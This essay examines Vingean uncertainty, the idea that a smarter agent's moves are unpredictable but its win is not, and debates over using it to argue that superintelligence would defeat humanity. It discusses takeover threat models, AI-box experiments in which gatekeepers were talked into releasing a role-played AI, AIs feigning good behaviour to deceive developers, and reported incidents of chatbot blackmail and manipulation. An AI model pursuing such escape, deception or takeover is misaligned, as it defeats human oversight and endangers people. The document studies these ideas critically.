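# Predicting defeat without predicting the moves: Vingean uncertainty as an argument for AI catastrophe, and its critics

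## How one can foresee the winner but not the moves

Vingean uncertainty means being less sure of a smarter agent's next action but more sure of the outcome it will bring about. In the usual example, a person playing chess against a strong engine can't predict its moves but can be very confident that it will win. The idea is named after Vernor Vinge (1944–2024), an American science fiction writer who also taught mathematics and computer science. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, developed most of it. He and others use it to argue that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than any human at almost every mental task, could defeat humanity by means that nobody can name beforehand. That argument rests on a more modest one about prediction, which this section explains first.

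In 1962, in his last year of high school, Vinge wanted to write about the first man with a direct link between mind and computer. His younger sister found the plot dull, except for a preliminary experiment on a chimpanzee, so he wrote about the chimpanzee instead. In "Bookworm, Run!", which the magazine *Analog* published in 1966, the animal accidentally gains access to all the US government's files and escapes from the most secure post in the country. The general who recaptures him, mostly by luck, doesn't want anyone to try the technique on a man, because people can't outthink something smarter than they are. The story about the man was supposed to come next, but Vinge recalls in *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge* (2001) that he never wrote it. He once tried something similar, and the editor John W. Campbell rejected it with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can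 anyone else."

Vinge took this as practical advice for writers to keep the superhuman character offstage, or show it as a child or in disguise. Yudkowsky turned it into the rule that characters can't be much smarter than their authors, since an author who knew how such a character would think would have to be that smart. The rule appears in *Vinge's Law* on Arbital, a former online encyclopedia with a large section on AI alignment. Outside fiction, Vinge's law is the claim that you can't predict exactly what someone smarter than you will do, because if you could, you would be as smart yourself. Some writers call this version Vinge's principle.

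James Wallace Harris rejects even the literary rule. In *If We Can't Imagine Human Superintelligence, Can We Describe It in Fiction?* (2025), he calls Campbell's verdict silly, since Campbell himself had published stories about superhumans and had printed tales of space travel decades before NASA. But Harris's most believable examples, such as the janitor in *Flowers for Algernon* who becomes a genius after an operation, stay within the range of abilities that some humans already have. They also mostly describe what the clever character achieves, which an author can do without reproducing the thinking. Authors can also cheat a little by choosing only puzzles that the character is able to solve, or by introducing the necessary tools chapters earlier. Larry Niven has pointed out that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months. This makes it easy to fake faster thinking,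 but better thinking is much harder to fake.

### The argument from Deep Blue

Deep Blue was the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in a match in 1997. If you could predict every move it would make, you could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves yourself. Its programmers couldn't play that well, so they couldn't have predicted its moves. But they knew how it chose among moves, so they knew it would steer the game towards winning positions. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* concludes that people can predict the consequences of such a program's moves better than the moves themselves.

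In *Unpredictability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) argues by contradiction that a person cannot accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. If a person could, they could make the same decisions and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.

This nearly follows from the meaning of "smarter", and it shows only that nobody can predict *all* the decisions. Many single decisions are still easy to predict. When Deep Blue's king is in check and there is only one legal move, anyone who knows the rules can predict it. Yampolskiy grants that forecasts can beat random guessing, and claims only that there is a limit to how good they can get.

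A reader of Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* raised a different worry, asking whether a person with a pencil could work through all of Deep Blue's computations and so predict its moves exactly. In principle they could, though it would take an absurd amount of time. The entry already restricts its claim to prediction "without machine aid". This restriction matters because Vinge's law is about what observers can foresee with the thinking power they have, and someone who runs the program, on a computer or on paper, is relying on the program's computations as well.

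### What it means to believe that Kasparov is good at chess

In his 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky asks what you believe when you believe that a player is strong but can't predict the player's moves. In his example, Kasparov is playing a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky is far too weak a player to tell their levels of skill apart, and he can only guess the next move by looking for the best one he can find. He would therefore make the same guess for either player in any given position. Does his belief that Kasparov is the better player lead him to expect anything, or does it only reflect his ignorance?

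He answers that the belief is about how the game ends. He expects a final position in the class "Kasparov wins", rather than a draw or a win for Mr. G. That class is enormous and vague, but a vast number of possible final positions fall outside it, and any of them would count against the belief. The probability he places on the class measures how much better he thinks Kasparov is.

The essay's other example is a friend driving you to the airport through a city you don't know. At each junction you have no idea whether the car will go left, right or straight on, but you are confident of arriving. You would be just as confident if the friend lived on the other side of town and took different roads.

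Yudkowsky rightly finds it odd that you can predict a friend will get you to the airport without predicting the turns. People usually predict the end of a process by running it forward step by step, as astronomers do with the planets. Sometimes there is a shortcut. If a coin starts at heads and is turned over every minute, you can work out that it will show heads after a hundred minutes without going through each step. But the same shortcut also gives the coin's face at minute 37, while what you know about the friend gives you the destination and none of the turns. You don't even need to know the starting point, only that the friend wants you to catch the flight, plans well enough to get you there, and knows the city.

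### RandomBlue

In *Expected Creative Surprises* (24 October 2008), Yudkowsky held that the unpredictability of intelligence is nothing like noise. If "I can't predict its moves" just meant "its moves look random to me", confidence about the result would be unjustified. The clearest demonstration of the difference is a thought experiment from Arbital.

Suppose you are playing chess against Deep Blue and, before each of its moves, you write down a probability for every legal move. You can be well calibrated without being good at predicting its moves. Calibration only requires that moves you give a 5 per cent chance are played about 5 per cent of the time, so if there are 20 legal moves and you give each 5 per cent, your calibration is perfect. Now suppose a second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to the probabilities you wrote down for Deep Blue. If you gave a knight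 move 12 per cent, RandomBlue plays it 12 per cent of the time. Your forecast of the next move is therefore the same for both players in every position.

Your forecast for the game is the reverse. You expect to lose to Deep Blue, and you expect to beat RandomBlue.

An example with invented numbers shows how the same predictions about moves can go with very different results. Suppose that on each of 40 turns you see two plausible moves for your opponent and give each a 50 per cent chance. One of them is a blunder that lets you win a piece a few moves later, further ahead than you can see. Deep Blue's search reaches that far, so it picks the sound move all 40 times. RandomBlue in effect tosses a coin on each turn, so its chance of avoiding all 40 blunders is 1 in 2^40, or about one in a trillion. Your 50 per cent estimates are equally well calibrated in both games, even though RandomBlue's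 moves are really random and Deep Blue's are uncertain only because you can't see its reason for choosing them.

The same difference explains how to react to a surprising move. Deep Blue plays a move only when it estimates a higher chance of winning with that move than with any other. If it plays a move you thought unlikely because it looked poor, then its much deeper search rated that move above all the others, including the one you thought best. The most likely explanation is that the move is good in some way you missed, so your prospects have got worse. If RandomBlue plays the same move in the same position, it has randomly picked a move that you were right to think bad, and you should expect to win sooner.

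A surprising move is bad news only when you already have grounds to think the player is skilled, because surprise alone doesn't show strength. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, allows that an AI can baffle people while being less competent than they are, if it searches among options that humans have trouble handling.

A reasoner with unlimited computing power couldn't hold both forecasts at once. Given your own replies, the probabilities of the opponent's successive moves multiply to give the probability of a complete game, and each complete game has a known result. Adding up the probabilities of all the games the opponent wins gives the opponent's chance of winning. Anyone who gave Deep Blue and RandomBlue the same move probabilities in every position, and who could carry out that sum, would have to give them the same chance of victory.

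No human can carry out this calculation, because there are far too many possible games. The belief that Deep Blue will win has to come instead from its record and from knowing how it selects moves. People lack what Arbital calls "logical omniscience", the ability to see everything that follows from what one already knows. A logically omniscient observer who knew the program would also have worked out its actual moves, so the 50 per cent probabilities would become certainties, and a RandomBlue built on them would play exactly like Deep Blue. The gap between the two forecasts exists only for observers who, like us, can't compute everything.

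### Putting a number on it

Chess players have a standard way of stating how confident one should be about the result. An Elo rating, which takes its name from the physicist Arpad Elo, is a number for playing strength. If the opponent's rating is d points higher than yours, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. With equal ratings this gives 0.5. A gap of 400 points gives 1/11, or about 0.09. A gap of 2,000 points, say between a club player at 1,600 and an engine at 3,600, gives 1/100,001. The weaker side should expect about one point in 100,000 games. Nothing in the formula refers to any particular move.

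The last figure is uncertain. Ratings are based on games already played, and people play very few rated games across a gap of 2,000 points. Engines' ratings come mostly from games against other engines. The figure of one in 100,000 therefore comes from extending a curve well past the games that support it, and the true figure could be ten times higher or lower without anyone noticing. Nobody doubts that the stronger side would win. The formula also applies to ordinary games in which both sides start with all their pieces, so it isn't enough to predict results at odds, when the stronger side starts without one or more pieces.

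### Where the reasoning stops working

The forecast depends on knowing the player's goal, and Yudkowsky says explicitly that this is why he can predict the result of Kasparov's game. Had Kasparov secretly agreed to throw the game, the same reasoning would have led to the wrong prediction with the same confidence. Arbital allows for some inference without a known goal, though it is much less informative than a prediction of who will win. People who found a well-made alien machine might recognise metal pipes or superconducting cables as efficient ways of moving things and power around, and conclude that a capable designer had built it for *some* purpose.

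The domain also has to be rich, meaning too complex for the best play to be known. Tic-tac-toe is the standard counterexample. Most adults who have played a few games can force at least a draw, and as AISafety.info's *What is Vinge's principle?* explains, a superintelligence could not beat them, because no undiscovered winning strategy exists. In chess, nobody plays close to perfectly, so a player can be better than you in ways you can't anticipate. The same entry gives a rule of thumb that a domain must be rich if people keep finding better strategies in it.

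The literature is inconsistent about whether chess is a rich domain. AISafety.info calls a domain rich if *either* the space of strategies is too large for people to find the best ones *or* its known workings don't let anyone place firm bounds on what is achievable. *Rich domain* requires both, as a matter of degree. Chess has trouble meeting the second condition because its rules set firm bounds, and *Logical game* accordingly counts it as a narrow domain so long as nothing exists except the board and the two players. In the real world, a player can also bribe the opponent, drug them, or move the pieces when they aren't looking. The forecast about Deep Blue depends only on the size of the strategy space, which is large enough in chess. The second condition becomes important once the contest extends beyond the board. According to *Real is rich*, nearly all real-world problems are rich, or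 could be for all anyone knows, because most things in the world are entangled with so many others.

Even at tic-tac-toe, a human player is safe from a machine only if the machine can't act outside the game. Yudkowsky imagines one that can't win on the board, so it turns some of its transistors into a radio, connects to the internet, and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch the human player in the face.

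### What one can still know about a smarter mind

Arbital explicitly rejects the claim that we can know nothing about beings smarter than ourselves. That claim is incompatible with Vingean uncertainty, which includes a confident prediction, because anyone who accepted it would have no grounds for expecting a superintelligence to win or lose. It is easy to mistakenly infer the claim from Vinge's law, and Vinge himself leaned towards it. He wrote that once minds greater than ours exist, "the world will pass beyond our understanding", and he compared people trying to see past that point to a dog trying to predict television.

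Others have gone further and listed things they think are predictable. Yampolskiy quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who expects that a superintelligence would spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and that the behavior of competing superintelligences would be partly predictable from economics. Yampolskiy also quotes Michael Nielsen, who uses the laws of physics to rule out some futures. Likewise, people know enough chemistry to say that no agent, however smart, will turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents.

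Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability will always make a completely safe AI impossible. This goes beyond the proof, which concerns only the steps an AI takes. The passenger on the way to the airport can't predict the driver's turns either, but has good reason to expect to arrive if the driver wants to go there and knows the roads.

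## From the chess example to the claim that humanity would lose

In 2023 Yudkowsky put the argument to a general audience in a six-minute TED talk. He predicted that AI companies would eventually build something that was smarter than people and "does not want what we want". He said he couldn't predict exactly how a conflict with it would go, for the same reason that he couldn't predict exactly how a member of the audience would lose to Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, though he could "predict who wins the game".

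Robert Miles, who makes videos explaining AI safety, uses the example of an amateur playing a chess master instead of a computer. The reasoning still works because it depends only on a large gap in skill.

Yudkowsky explained what he thinks carries over from chess in an interview that year on *Bankless*, a cryptocurrency podcast, starting with share prices. You can't reliably guess next week's price of Microsoft shares better than the market does, because today's price already reflects whatever you know. Markets do make mistakes, but if you could spot an error in even one price out of ten, you could double your money every day, and nobody can. Yudkowsky calls such a price efficient *relative to you*. Stockfish's moves are efficient in the same sense. If you replace one with a move of your own, you will do worse, even if Stockfish's move wasn't the best possible. A superintelligence, as he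 uses the word, would have this advantage over all of humanity in every field.

This is a strong definition, but it doesn't guarantee that the AI will win. It implies that the AI will do at least as well as people could in its position, which at tic-tac-toe may mean only a draw. The argument therefore also needs a claim about the AI's position.

### The four premises

To get from chess to catastrophe, the argument needs all of these:

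1. Someone builds an AI far abler than people across real-world domains.
2. Its goals conflict with human survival.
3. The world is a rich domain, and the AI can win in it from the position it starts in.
4. In a contest of that kind, the abler side wins.

If all four premises are true, humanity loses. The chess example supports the fourth premise and the claim that nobody can name the winning moves beforehand. It doesn't support the other three, which are easy to overlook because they hold automatically in a chess game. Ratings show which player is stronger, the rules set the players against each other, and both sides start with the same pieces. Someone who is 99.9 per cent sure of premise 4 but gives premise 2 a 10 per cent chance of being true can't consistently give the whole argument more than a 10 per cent chance of being sound.

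For premise 1, Yudkowsky points to AlphaZero, a program that overtook all accumulated human knowledge of the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself. He gives the example in *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. AlphaZero shows that a program can surpass human ability in Go. Whether and when AI will do so in everything else is a forecast about technology, and Yudkowsky is much less sure of the timing than of the endpoint. In the TED talk, his "wild guess" was that getting there would take between zero and two more breakthroughs as big as the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

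He and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, limit the thesis of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to a superintelligence made "using anything remotely like current techniques", as quoted in Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die*. That condition belongs to premise 2, because they don't trust current techniques to produce the right goals. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) describes the book's forecast as an "easy call" that people will lose control of superhuman AI by default, but it is easy only for a reader who has already granted the first three premises.

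### The same inference with good goals

If a superintelligence wanted people to be healthy and free, nobody could say which treatments it would invent, but one could expect it to succeed for the same reasons that one expects Stockfish to win. Premise 4 therefore supports a wonderful future as much as it supports extinction, and which one to expect depends on premise 2. Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence with good goals is possible. In *AGI Ruin* he writes that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He objects that they don't have the textbook and may get only one try.

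The difference between ability and goals came up in Yudkowsky's August 2023 debate with the programmer George Hotz, in an exchange that a reader transcribed in the comments on *Summary of and Thoughts on the Hotz Yudkowsky Debate*. Hotz asked whether we would be dead if aliens turned up. Yudkowsky replied, "It depends on the aliens," and gave them perhaps a five per cent chance of being nice. Hotz pointed out that aliens who had got here would have the *ability* to kill us, and Yudkowsky agreed at once. Hotz also granted that against minds billions of times smarter than humanity "we're in trouble". Another reader gave the aliens at least a 50 per cent chance of being as morally knowledgeable as the wisest humans, but didn't dispute that they would win a fight.

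The preface to *AGI Ruin* gives three reasons to expect an AI to have bad goals. The first, orthogonality, is the claim that intelligence can serve almost any goal, so a very smart AI isn't automatically kind. The second is that engineers don't know how to give an AI the goals they intend. The third, instrumental convergence, is the claim that very different goals call for the same intermediate steps, such as acquiring resources and avoiding interference. For example, an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would have a use for the atoms in human bodies, even though it wouldn't hate people.

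These reasons are meant to make the result predictable even when the goal isn't. In a 2026 debate with Yudkowsky, an anonymous opponent argued that an unpredictable future doesn't justify confident forecasts. Yudkowsky replied that because you don't know which lottery number will win, you should be confident that yours won't.

The comparison works only if human-friendly goals are as rare among the AIs that people might build as winning tickets are in a lottery. Developers train models on human writing and then reward the behaviour they like, so they don't draw goals at random. In another interview in 2023, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Yudkowsky that training on human text might produce something like human psychology. Yudkowsky replied that an actor who plays a character doesn't become that character. He allowed that human text might make a good outcome ten times more likely,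 but said this was little help when the starting probability was close to zero. Most of the disagreement about catastrophe is about that starting probability, and chess results provide no evidence about it.

Stephen Wolfram, the physicist and software designer, questioned premise 2 on different grounds in a debate with Yudkowsky that lasted more than four hours in November 2024. According to the description of Machine Learning Street Talk's *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk* (2024), he doubted that AI systems would necessarily develop the goal-directed behaviour that Yudkowsky fears. A listener's notes, *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk* (2024), add that Wolfram has long been used to facing computers smarter than he is, and that he thinks the universe is smarter than he is too. If so, being outclassed isn't enough to make us lose, because the universe has no goal opposed to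 ours. To answer this, Yudkowsky and Soares need only a thin notion of wanting, which a review in Lawfare explains as the ordinary sense in which a chess engine behaves as if it wants to win. Stockfish defends its pieces and lays traps whether or not it feels anything. Their argument therefore doesn't require AI systems to have feelings, but it leaves open whether training will produce systems that pursue anything so single-mindedly outside a game.

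### Why people couldn't just check the plan

A chess player can't reject the opponent's moves, but the people who build an AI might hope to read its proposals and reject the dangerous ones. Yudkowsky argues against this hope in points 28 to 30 of *AGI Ruin*.

Point 28 is that an AI smarter than us in some domain searches options we never consider, so we can't examine them all or foresee everything its outputs would lead to. Point 29 is that its outputs take effect through the real world, which is huge and only partly known to us, so we can't tell from inspecting an output whether its consequences will be good. Point 30 applies this to what he calls a pivotal act, one powerful enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. If people can't perform such an act today, an AI that can must be using facts about the world that they lack, and they would need those facts to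 check its plan. He concludes that an AI whose plans people could fully follow before carrying them out would be much weaker than humans in that domain.

One reply is that checking an answer is often far easier than finding it. It may be that nobody can find the two prime factors of a certain 600-digit number, yet anyone with a computer can instantly confirm them once they are given. People could therefore safely get a lot of useful work from an AI they can't match, provided they ask only for things they can check. This doesn't refute point 30, which is about plans that change the world, because there is no such quick test for those plans. Yudkowsky objects that work people can check wouldn't stop another developer from building something lethal a few months later. His case here therefore depends on competition between developers as well as on the limits of human foresight.

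In point 36, he writes that a superintelligence might be unable to beat a person at tic-tac-toe played strictly by the rules, but that human minds are a complicated domain that people understand poorly. He cites optical illusions, hypnosis and psychosis as signs of how strangely brains can respond. Someone facing a superintelligence in that domain, he argues, should expect to lose to a strategy they wouldn't understand even after seeing it. He concludes that confining an AI to a sealed computer, where it can only exchange messages with its operators, will work only if the AI is fairly weak.

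These points matter more to *AGI Ruin* than chess does. A chess player knows all the rules and, after losing, can usually be shown how the winning combination worked. According to Yudkowsky, people don't know all the rules of the real world.

He had tried something like the sealed computer in 2002. According to The Spectator, a person playing the AI had two hours to persuade a gatekeeper over online chat to let it out. At least two gatekeepers did, even though they knew the "AI" was supposed to be dangerous and it had nothing of value to offer them. This is some evidence that conversation alone can be enough, but releasing an imaginary AI is a much easier decision than releasing a real one.

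The corresponding chapter of the 2025 book is titled "We'd Lose". Its online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 6*, lists questions the chapter takes up, including how an AI could threaten anyone while stuck inside a computer and whether it would take a long time to gain a decisive technological lead. These questions concern premise 3, and they don't arise for Stockfish, which starts every game with a full set of pieces. The authors concede that the AI's starting position has a weakness. According to The Spectator, they say a new superintelligence would probably need humans at first to keep it working.

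### Hotz and the World Team

In the 2023 debate, Hotz challenged the chess analogy itself. He and Yudkowsky discussed the 1999 game in which Kasparov beat tens of thousands of people who voted on their moves over the internet. Hotz said the voters would have won easily with more practice. Yudkowsky answered that no group of humans could beat Stockfish 15, however much they practiced.

Yudkowsky is surely right that an amateur would lose to Stockfish, but Hotz pointed out that a superintelligence would face a civilisation with its own computers. He also argued that human brains had far more computing power than all the machines then in existence. Yudkowsky accepted this but thought it misleading, because people combine their thinking so badly. He also thought that the most powerful AIs would outmatch any number of humans and friendly AIs working together, and compared humans to planets, the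 friendly AIs to moons, and the most powerful AIs to suns.

That picture assumes that the AIs would act together. Hotz asked why the fight would be humans against machines, when humans mostly fight one another. The dispute came down to the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. The next day, in *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Hotz (writing as geohot, 2023) was pleased to have found an "empirical point of disagreement". Yudkowsky thinks superintelligences could cooperate in a single round of the game, and Hotz thinks they couldn't. Yudkowsky argues, as in *AGI Ruin*, that such AIs could rely on each other's commitments by reasoning about each other's code, and that humans could not take part. Hotz expects AIs to remain masses of numbers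 that nobody can read in this way.

One reader of *Summary of and Thoughts on the Hotz Yudkowsky Debate* cited theoretical work in which programs that can examine each other's code cooperate. Others objected that an AI would still have to know that the other was really running the code it had shown. This objection seems to be a serious problem for Yudkowsky's prediction. If Hotz is right, there may be no single "abler side" and the two-player analogy fails, but people would then be living among superintelligences at war with one another.

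*Some thoughts on George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky* fairly criticizes Hotz and Yudkowsky for agreeing that human-level minds can't predict superhuman ones, then spending much of the debate arguing about what strategies superhuman minds would adopt. Vingean uncertainty allows forecasts of results that an agent wants, but a forecast that AIs will form an alliance is partly about their methods, so it needs separate support.

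### The objection that this is prophecy

The physicist David Deutsch holds that nobody can foresee the growth of knowledge, because anyone who foresaw a discovery in detail would already have made it. On his view, a forecast that depends on knowledge not yet created is prophecy, however scientific it sounds. A superintelligence would presumably win by discovering things that people don't know, so predicting its victory looks like prophecy too.

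The natural reply is that we can predict Kasparov's win even if some of his ideas at the board are new to everyone. In an online argument over Deutsch's view, a defender answered that chess involves only small amounts of new knowledge in a very limited area. A novelist can likewise predict finishing a book without having worked out the whole plot. The defender said we can learn little from either example about large-scale forecasts that depend on new *types* of knowledge.

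The reply defeats the general form of the objection by showing that a result can be predictable even when the ideas leading to it are not. But the defender is right that confidence in Kasparov comes from a long record of his ideas working under fixed rules. No superintelligence has such a record, so the case for expecting its ideas to work has to come from premises 1 and 3.

Deutsch's followers have a second objection, to premise 1. They hold that humans are universal thinkers, able in principle to arrive at any idea any mind could have. An AI could then be faster or have more memory, but it could not think in a way that we can't. Even if that is true, speed alone may be enough for an AI to win. A chess player with one minute for the game will usually lose to an equally gifted player with a month, although either could in principle find every move.

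The dispute now also concerns whether to use probabilities at all. In *Is P Doom Meaningful*, the transcript of a 2024 debate, Vaden Masrani and Ben Chugg, two podcasters influenced by Deutsch, refused to give the host, Liron Shapira, any number for the chance of human extinction in the next hundred years. Chugg would accept numbers for asteroid strikes, where there are counts and physical models. Masrani wouldn't even say whether the risk was above one in a million. Yet when Shapira asked whether civilisation was standing on a solid bridge or a rickety one, Masrani said he didn't think it was going to collapse. He regards that as a belief and not a probability, but it too depends on what people and machines will discover over the next century, so if Deutsch's objection rules out predicting defeat, it also rules out predicting survival.

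## Whether the argument can be tested, and the demand for a concrete pathway

Many critics who are willing to put numbers on the future still call the argument unfalsifiable, meaning that it is compatible with every observation anyone could make, so that no evidence could count against it. They use the word for three different complaints:

- Nobody can check the final prediction until it is too late.
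- The theory predicts nothing about earlier AI systems.
- Believers can dismiss any proposed defence by saying that the AI would think of something else.

The complaint about the final prediction is correct, but it applies equally to forecasts that most people accept. Nobody has seen a full-scale nuclear war, but we have good reason to think one would kill an enormous number of people, because we know what a single bomb does to a city. The complaint about earlier AI systems is more serious, because such forecasts need support from smaller or earlier events, though critics could make it against a theory in any field. Only the complaint about dismissing defences is specific to Vingean uncertainty, because Vinge's law allows a believer to say that the AI would think of something else without saying what.

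A theory can be open to all three complaints and still be true. If a theory of doom and a theory of safety predict the same observations until the last moment, no earlier observation can favour either, so the theory of safety is just as hard to test.

### The Mechanize essay

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) state the complaint about earlier systems most fully in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI, and they begin by admitting that their critics expect the company's work to destroy the world. They have a stake in the dispute, since their company shouldn't exist if the book is right.

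They ask for a theory that has passed some test on existing systems, and they agree that it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as proof. They mainly dispute premise 2, about the AI's goals, and the idea that people will get only one try at making a superintelligence safe. They come close to granting premise 4, saying that after many generations of genetic enhancement, enhanced humans "could defeat all the unenhanced humans easily". Kraus (2025), *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, raises doubts about whether the abler side would win, which is a separate objection.

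Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes and produced creatures that like ice cream. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution can change only the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life, while training adjusts every parameter of the network directly. They think training is more like bringing up a child. If everyone around a child believes lending money at interest is immoral, the child will very probably grow up believing it too.

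This weakens the comparison with evolution, but even with fine control over the parameters, developers can't be sure how a model will act in situations its training never covered, which are the ones that worry Yudkowsky. Upbringing isn't always reliable either. S.K., who published a point-by-point reply on the forum LessWrong, points out that people raised to disapprove of extramarital sex often have it anyway.

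The book's online supplement does offer evidence from existing systems, listing six kinds of misbehaviour as signs of "alien drives". These include blackmail by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, an episode in which xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", and chatbots that drove users into delusions. Barnett and colleagues answer that this behaviour is rare and is human rather than alien, since Hitler was a human being. They add that millions of people use AIs every day, often in situations unlike the training data, and "rarely, if ever" catch one plotting to kill everyone.

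Yudkowsky and Soares give this good record little weight, because developers trained the models to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker's homemade cookies are poisoned. People could share cookies for many reasons, they argue, and nobody should assume an intent to kill without specific evidence.

The comparison leaves out the training. A closer one would be a job applicant at a firm that hires only people who seem friendly in the interview, where friendliness is only weak evidence of a kind character. S.K. adds that no AI at the time could take over or survive without people, so an AI would have gained nothing by trying. S.K. also mentions behaviour that is harder to call human. OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, developed a persona obsessed with spirals and told users to post messages about it on Reddit. Even an AI with ordinary human drives might not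 be safe, since ordinary humans have carried out genocides.

### Can good behaviour count against the theory?

If Yudkowsky and Soares count misbehaviour as evidence for their theory, they have to count its absence as evidence against it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of seeing incidents like these by 2025 was 90 per cent if the theory of alien drives is true, and 60 per cent if a more optimistic theory is true. Seeing them multiplies the odds in favour of alien drives by 90/60, or 1.5. Seeing none would have divided the odds by 40/10, or 4. On these numbers the theory was falsifiable, but it has gained only a little support, because the incidents were also likely under the more optimistic theory.

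Barnett and colleagues suspect that Yudkowsky and Soares are being less than honest. They say the two failed to foresee language models or to predict that AIs with today's abilities would be easy to make friendly, but then insisted that their theory had been compatible with the new evidence all along.

Some months before ChatGPT came out, Yudkowsky had already explained in *AGI Ruin*, which MIRI hosts, why the worst problems might not show up early. He therefore didn't invent the explanation to account for well-behaved chatbots. According to point 14, an AI has no real option of overthrowing its makers until it is able to succeed, so nobody can observe beforehand what it would do with that option. Point 13 considers an AI that behaves well in order to deceive its programmers. Yudkowsky guesses that about half the alignment problems of a superintelligence would first appear only after this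 kind of deception had.

But it also makes the theory harder to test. If we can learn little about later systems from early ones, then polite chatbots are only weak evidence against Yudkowsky, and Grok's outburst is only weak evidence for him.

In point 12, Yudkowsky comes closer to a prediction about systems that people can study safely. He warns that a problem may come back in a more intelligent system after developers have suppressed it with a first patch. Anyone can track a fault across generations of models and see whether the fix holds. But Yudkowsky says only that problems "may" recur, without saying how often, so a fix that held would not refute him.

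Other defenders reject the demand for experiments. When someone reposted Barnett and colleagues' essay on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2026, a commenter replied that arguments about future systems often have to rely on logic. The commenter also complained that when researchers produce the feared behaviour in a laboratory, sceptics dismiss it as contrived, even though the experiment was only meant to show that such behaviour is possible.

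Yudkowsky answers with a dialogue, *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology*. A spokesperson for an investment called the Ponzi Pyramid says that past investors got back 144 per cent in two years, so the next ones will too, and presents this as a purely empirical prediction. Another character, the Epistemologist, objects that nobody can get from past observations to future ones without a theory that connects them. This is a fair warning to anyone who infers from today's well-behaved AIs that later ones will behave well. But people understand Ponzi schemes and can show from the accounts why the payments must stop, and Yudkowsky still has to show that his theory of AI is as good as that.

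### Only one try

Barnett and colleagues also object to the book's sharp division between a time before AI can kill everyone and a time after. They give Microsoft as an example of intermediate power, since nobody could easily shut it down but it couldn't take over the world. They expect AIs to pass through a similar middle range, in which people can notice and correct problems, as they could if humans were genetically enhanced over many generations. Language models became much easier to control from GPT-1 to GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, saw what went wrong and patched it.

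Yudkowsky and Soares had anticipated the point about gradual progress with a story about enslaved dragons, which roast their owners once they are grown, no matter how long that takes. Barnett and colleagues reply that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether growing up slowly would make them safer. S.K. turns to AI 2027, a scenario in which a fictional company improves its AIs step by step and still ends up with one that works against it, because nobody noticed its predecessor's faults. The scenario shows that gradual improvement could fail, but it is fiction, so it isn't the evidence that Barnett and colleagues say is missing.

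Yudkowsky's stronger reply is already in point 3 of *AGI Ruin*, which accepts that people can learn many things from weaker systems and claims only that they can't correct a mistake that has killed them. Even if progress is gradual, some AI will be the first that could defeat humanity if it tried, and the methods that kept earlier AIs safe will have to work on that one. Barnett and colleagues are probably right that practice on weaker systems will help. But all their examples of successful patching come from models that couldn't have defeated humanity, so they don't show how well the patches would work on one that could.

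### "It will win" as a prediction

The prediction of defeat could be proved wrong, which is a good answer to the complaint that believers can dismiss any defence. "Stockfish will beat you" is a definite prediction even if nobody knows the moves, and a single draw would refute it. Likewise, a superintelligence that tried to defeat humanity and failed would refute the claim that it was bound to win.

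In chess, it is also reasonable to dismiss a defence without saying what is wrong with it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes an amateur who has beaten all his friends with a brilliant new opening and wants to bet his life savings on a match against Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion. Everyone can tell him not to bet, even if they can't find a flaw in the opening.

People can predict that a chess master will beat an amateur, without predicting the moves, because masters have beaten amateurs in a vast number of recorded games, including many in which the amateur thought their opening was brilliant. Elo ratings summarise that record. No superintelligence has competed against humanity, so the forecast that humanity would lose needs other support.

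Physics has predictions of this kind too. If a radioactive atom has a half-life of one minute, nobody can say when it will decay, but the chance that it lasts an hour is 1 in 2^60, or about one in a billion billion. Physicists are confident in that figure because they have measured huge numbers of atoms and found a law that fits them. The same law also gives the chance that the atom lasts two minutes or ten. Climate scientists can't forecast the weather two months ahead, but they project the climate for 2040 and 2070 as well as for 2100. So it is legitimate to predict an endpoint without predicting the path, but people who do it well can usually say something about the stages in between.

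One possible substitute for the record is the series of tasks that people once thought out of reach for AI. Early critics of Yudkowsky's scenarios asked how even a superintelligence could work out the shapes proteins fold into without already having planet-sized computers. He says he hears this objection less since Google DeepMind largely solved the problem with AlphaFold 2. This supports his argument because it shows that informed people can badly underestimate what a better method will achieve. But AlphaFold learned from a large collection of protein structures that scientists had already worked out, and nobody was trying to stop it, whereas an AI attempting a takeover would have no such collection of solved examples and would face human resistance.

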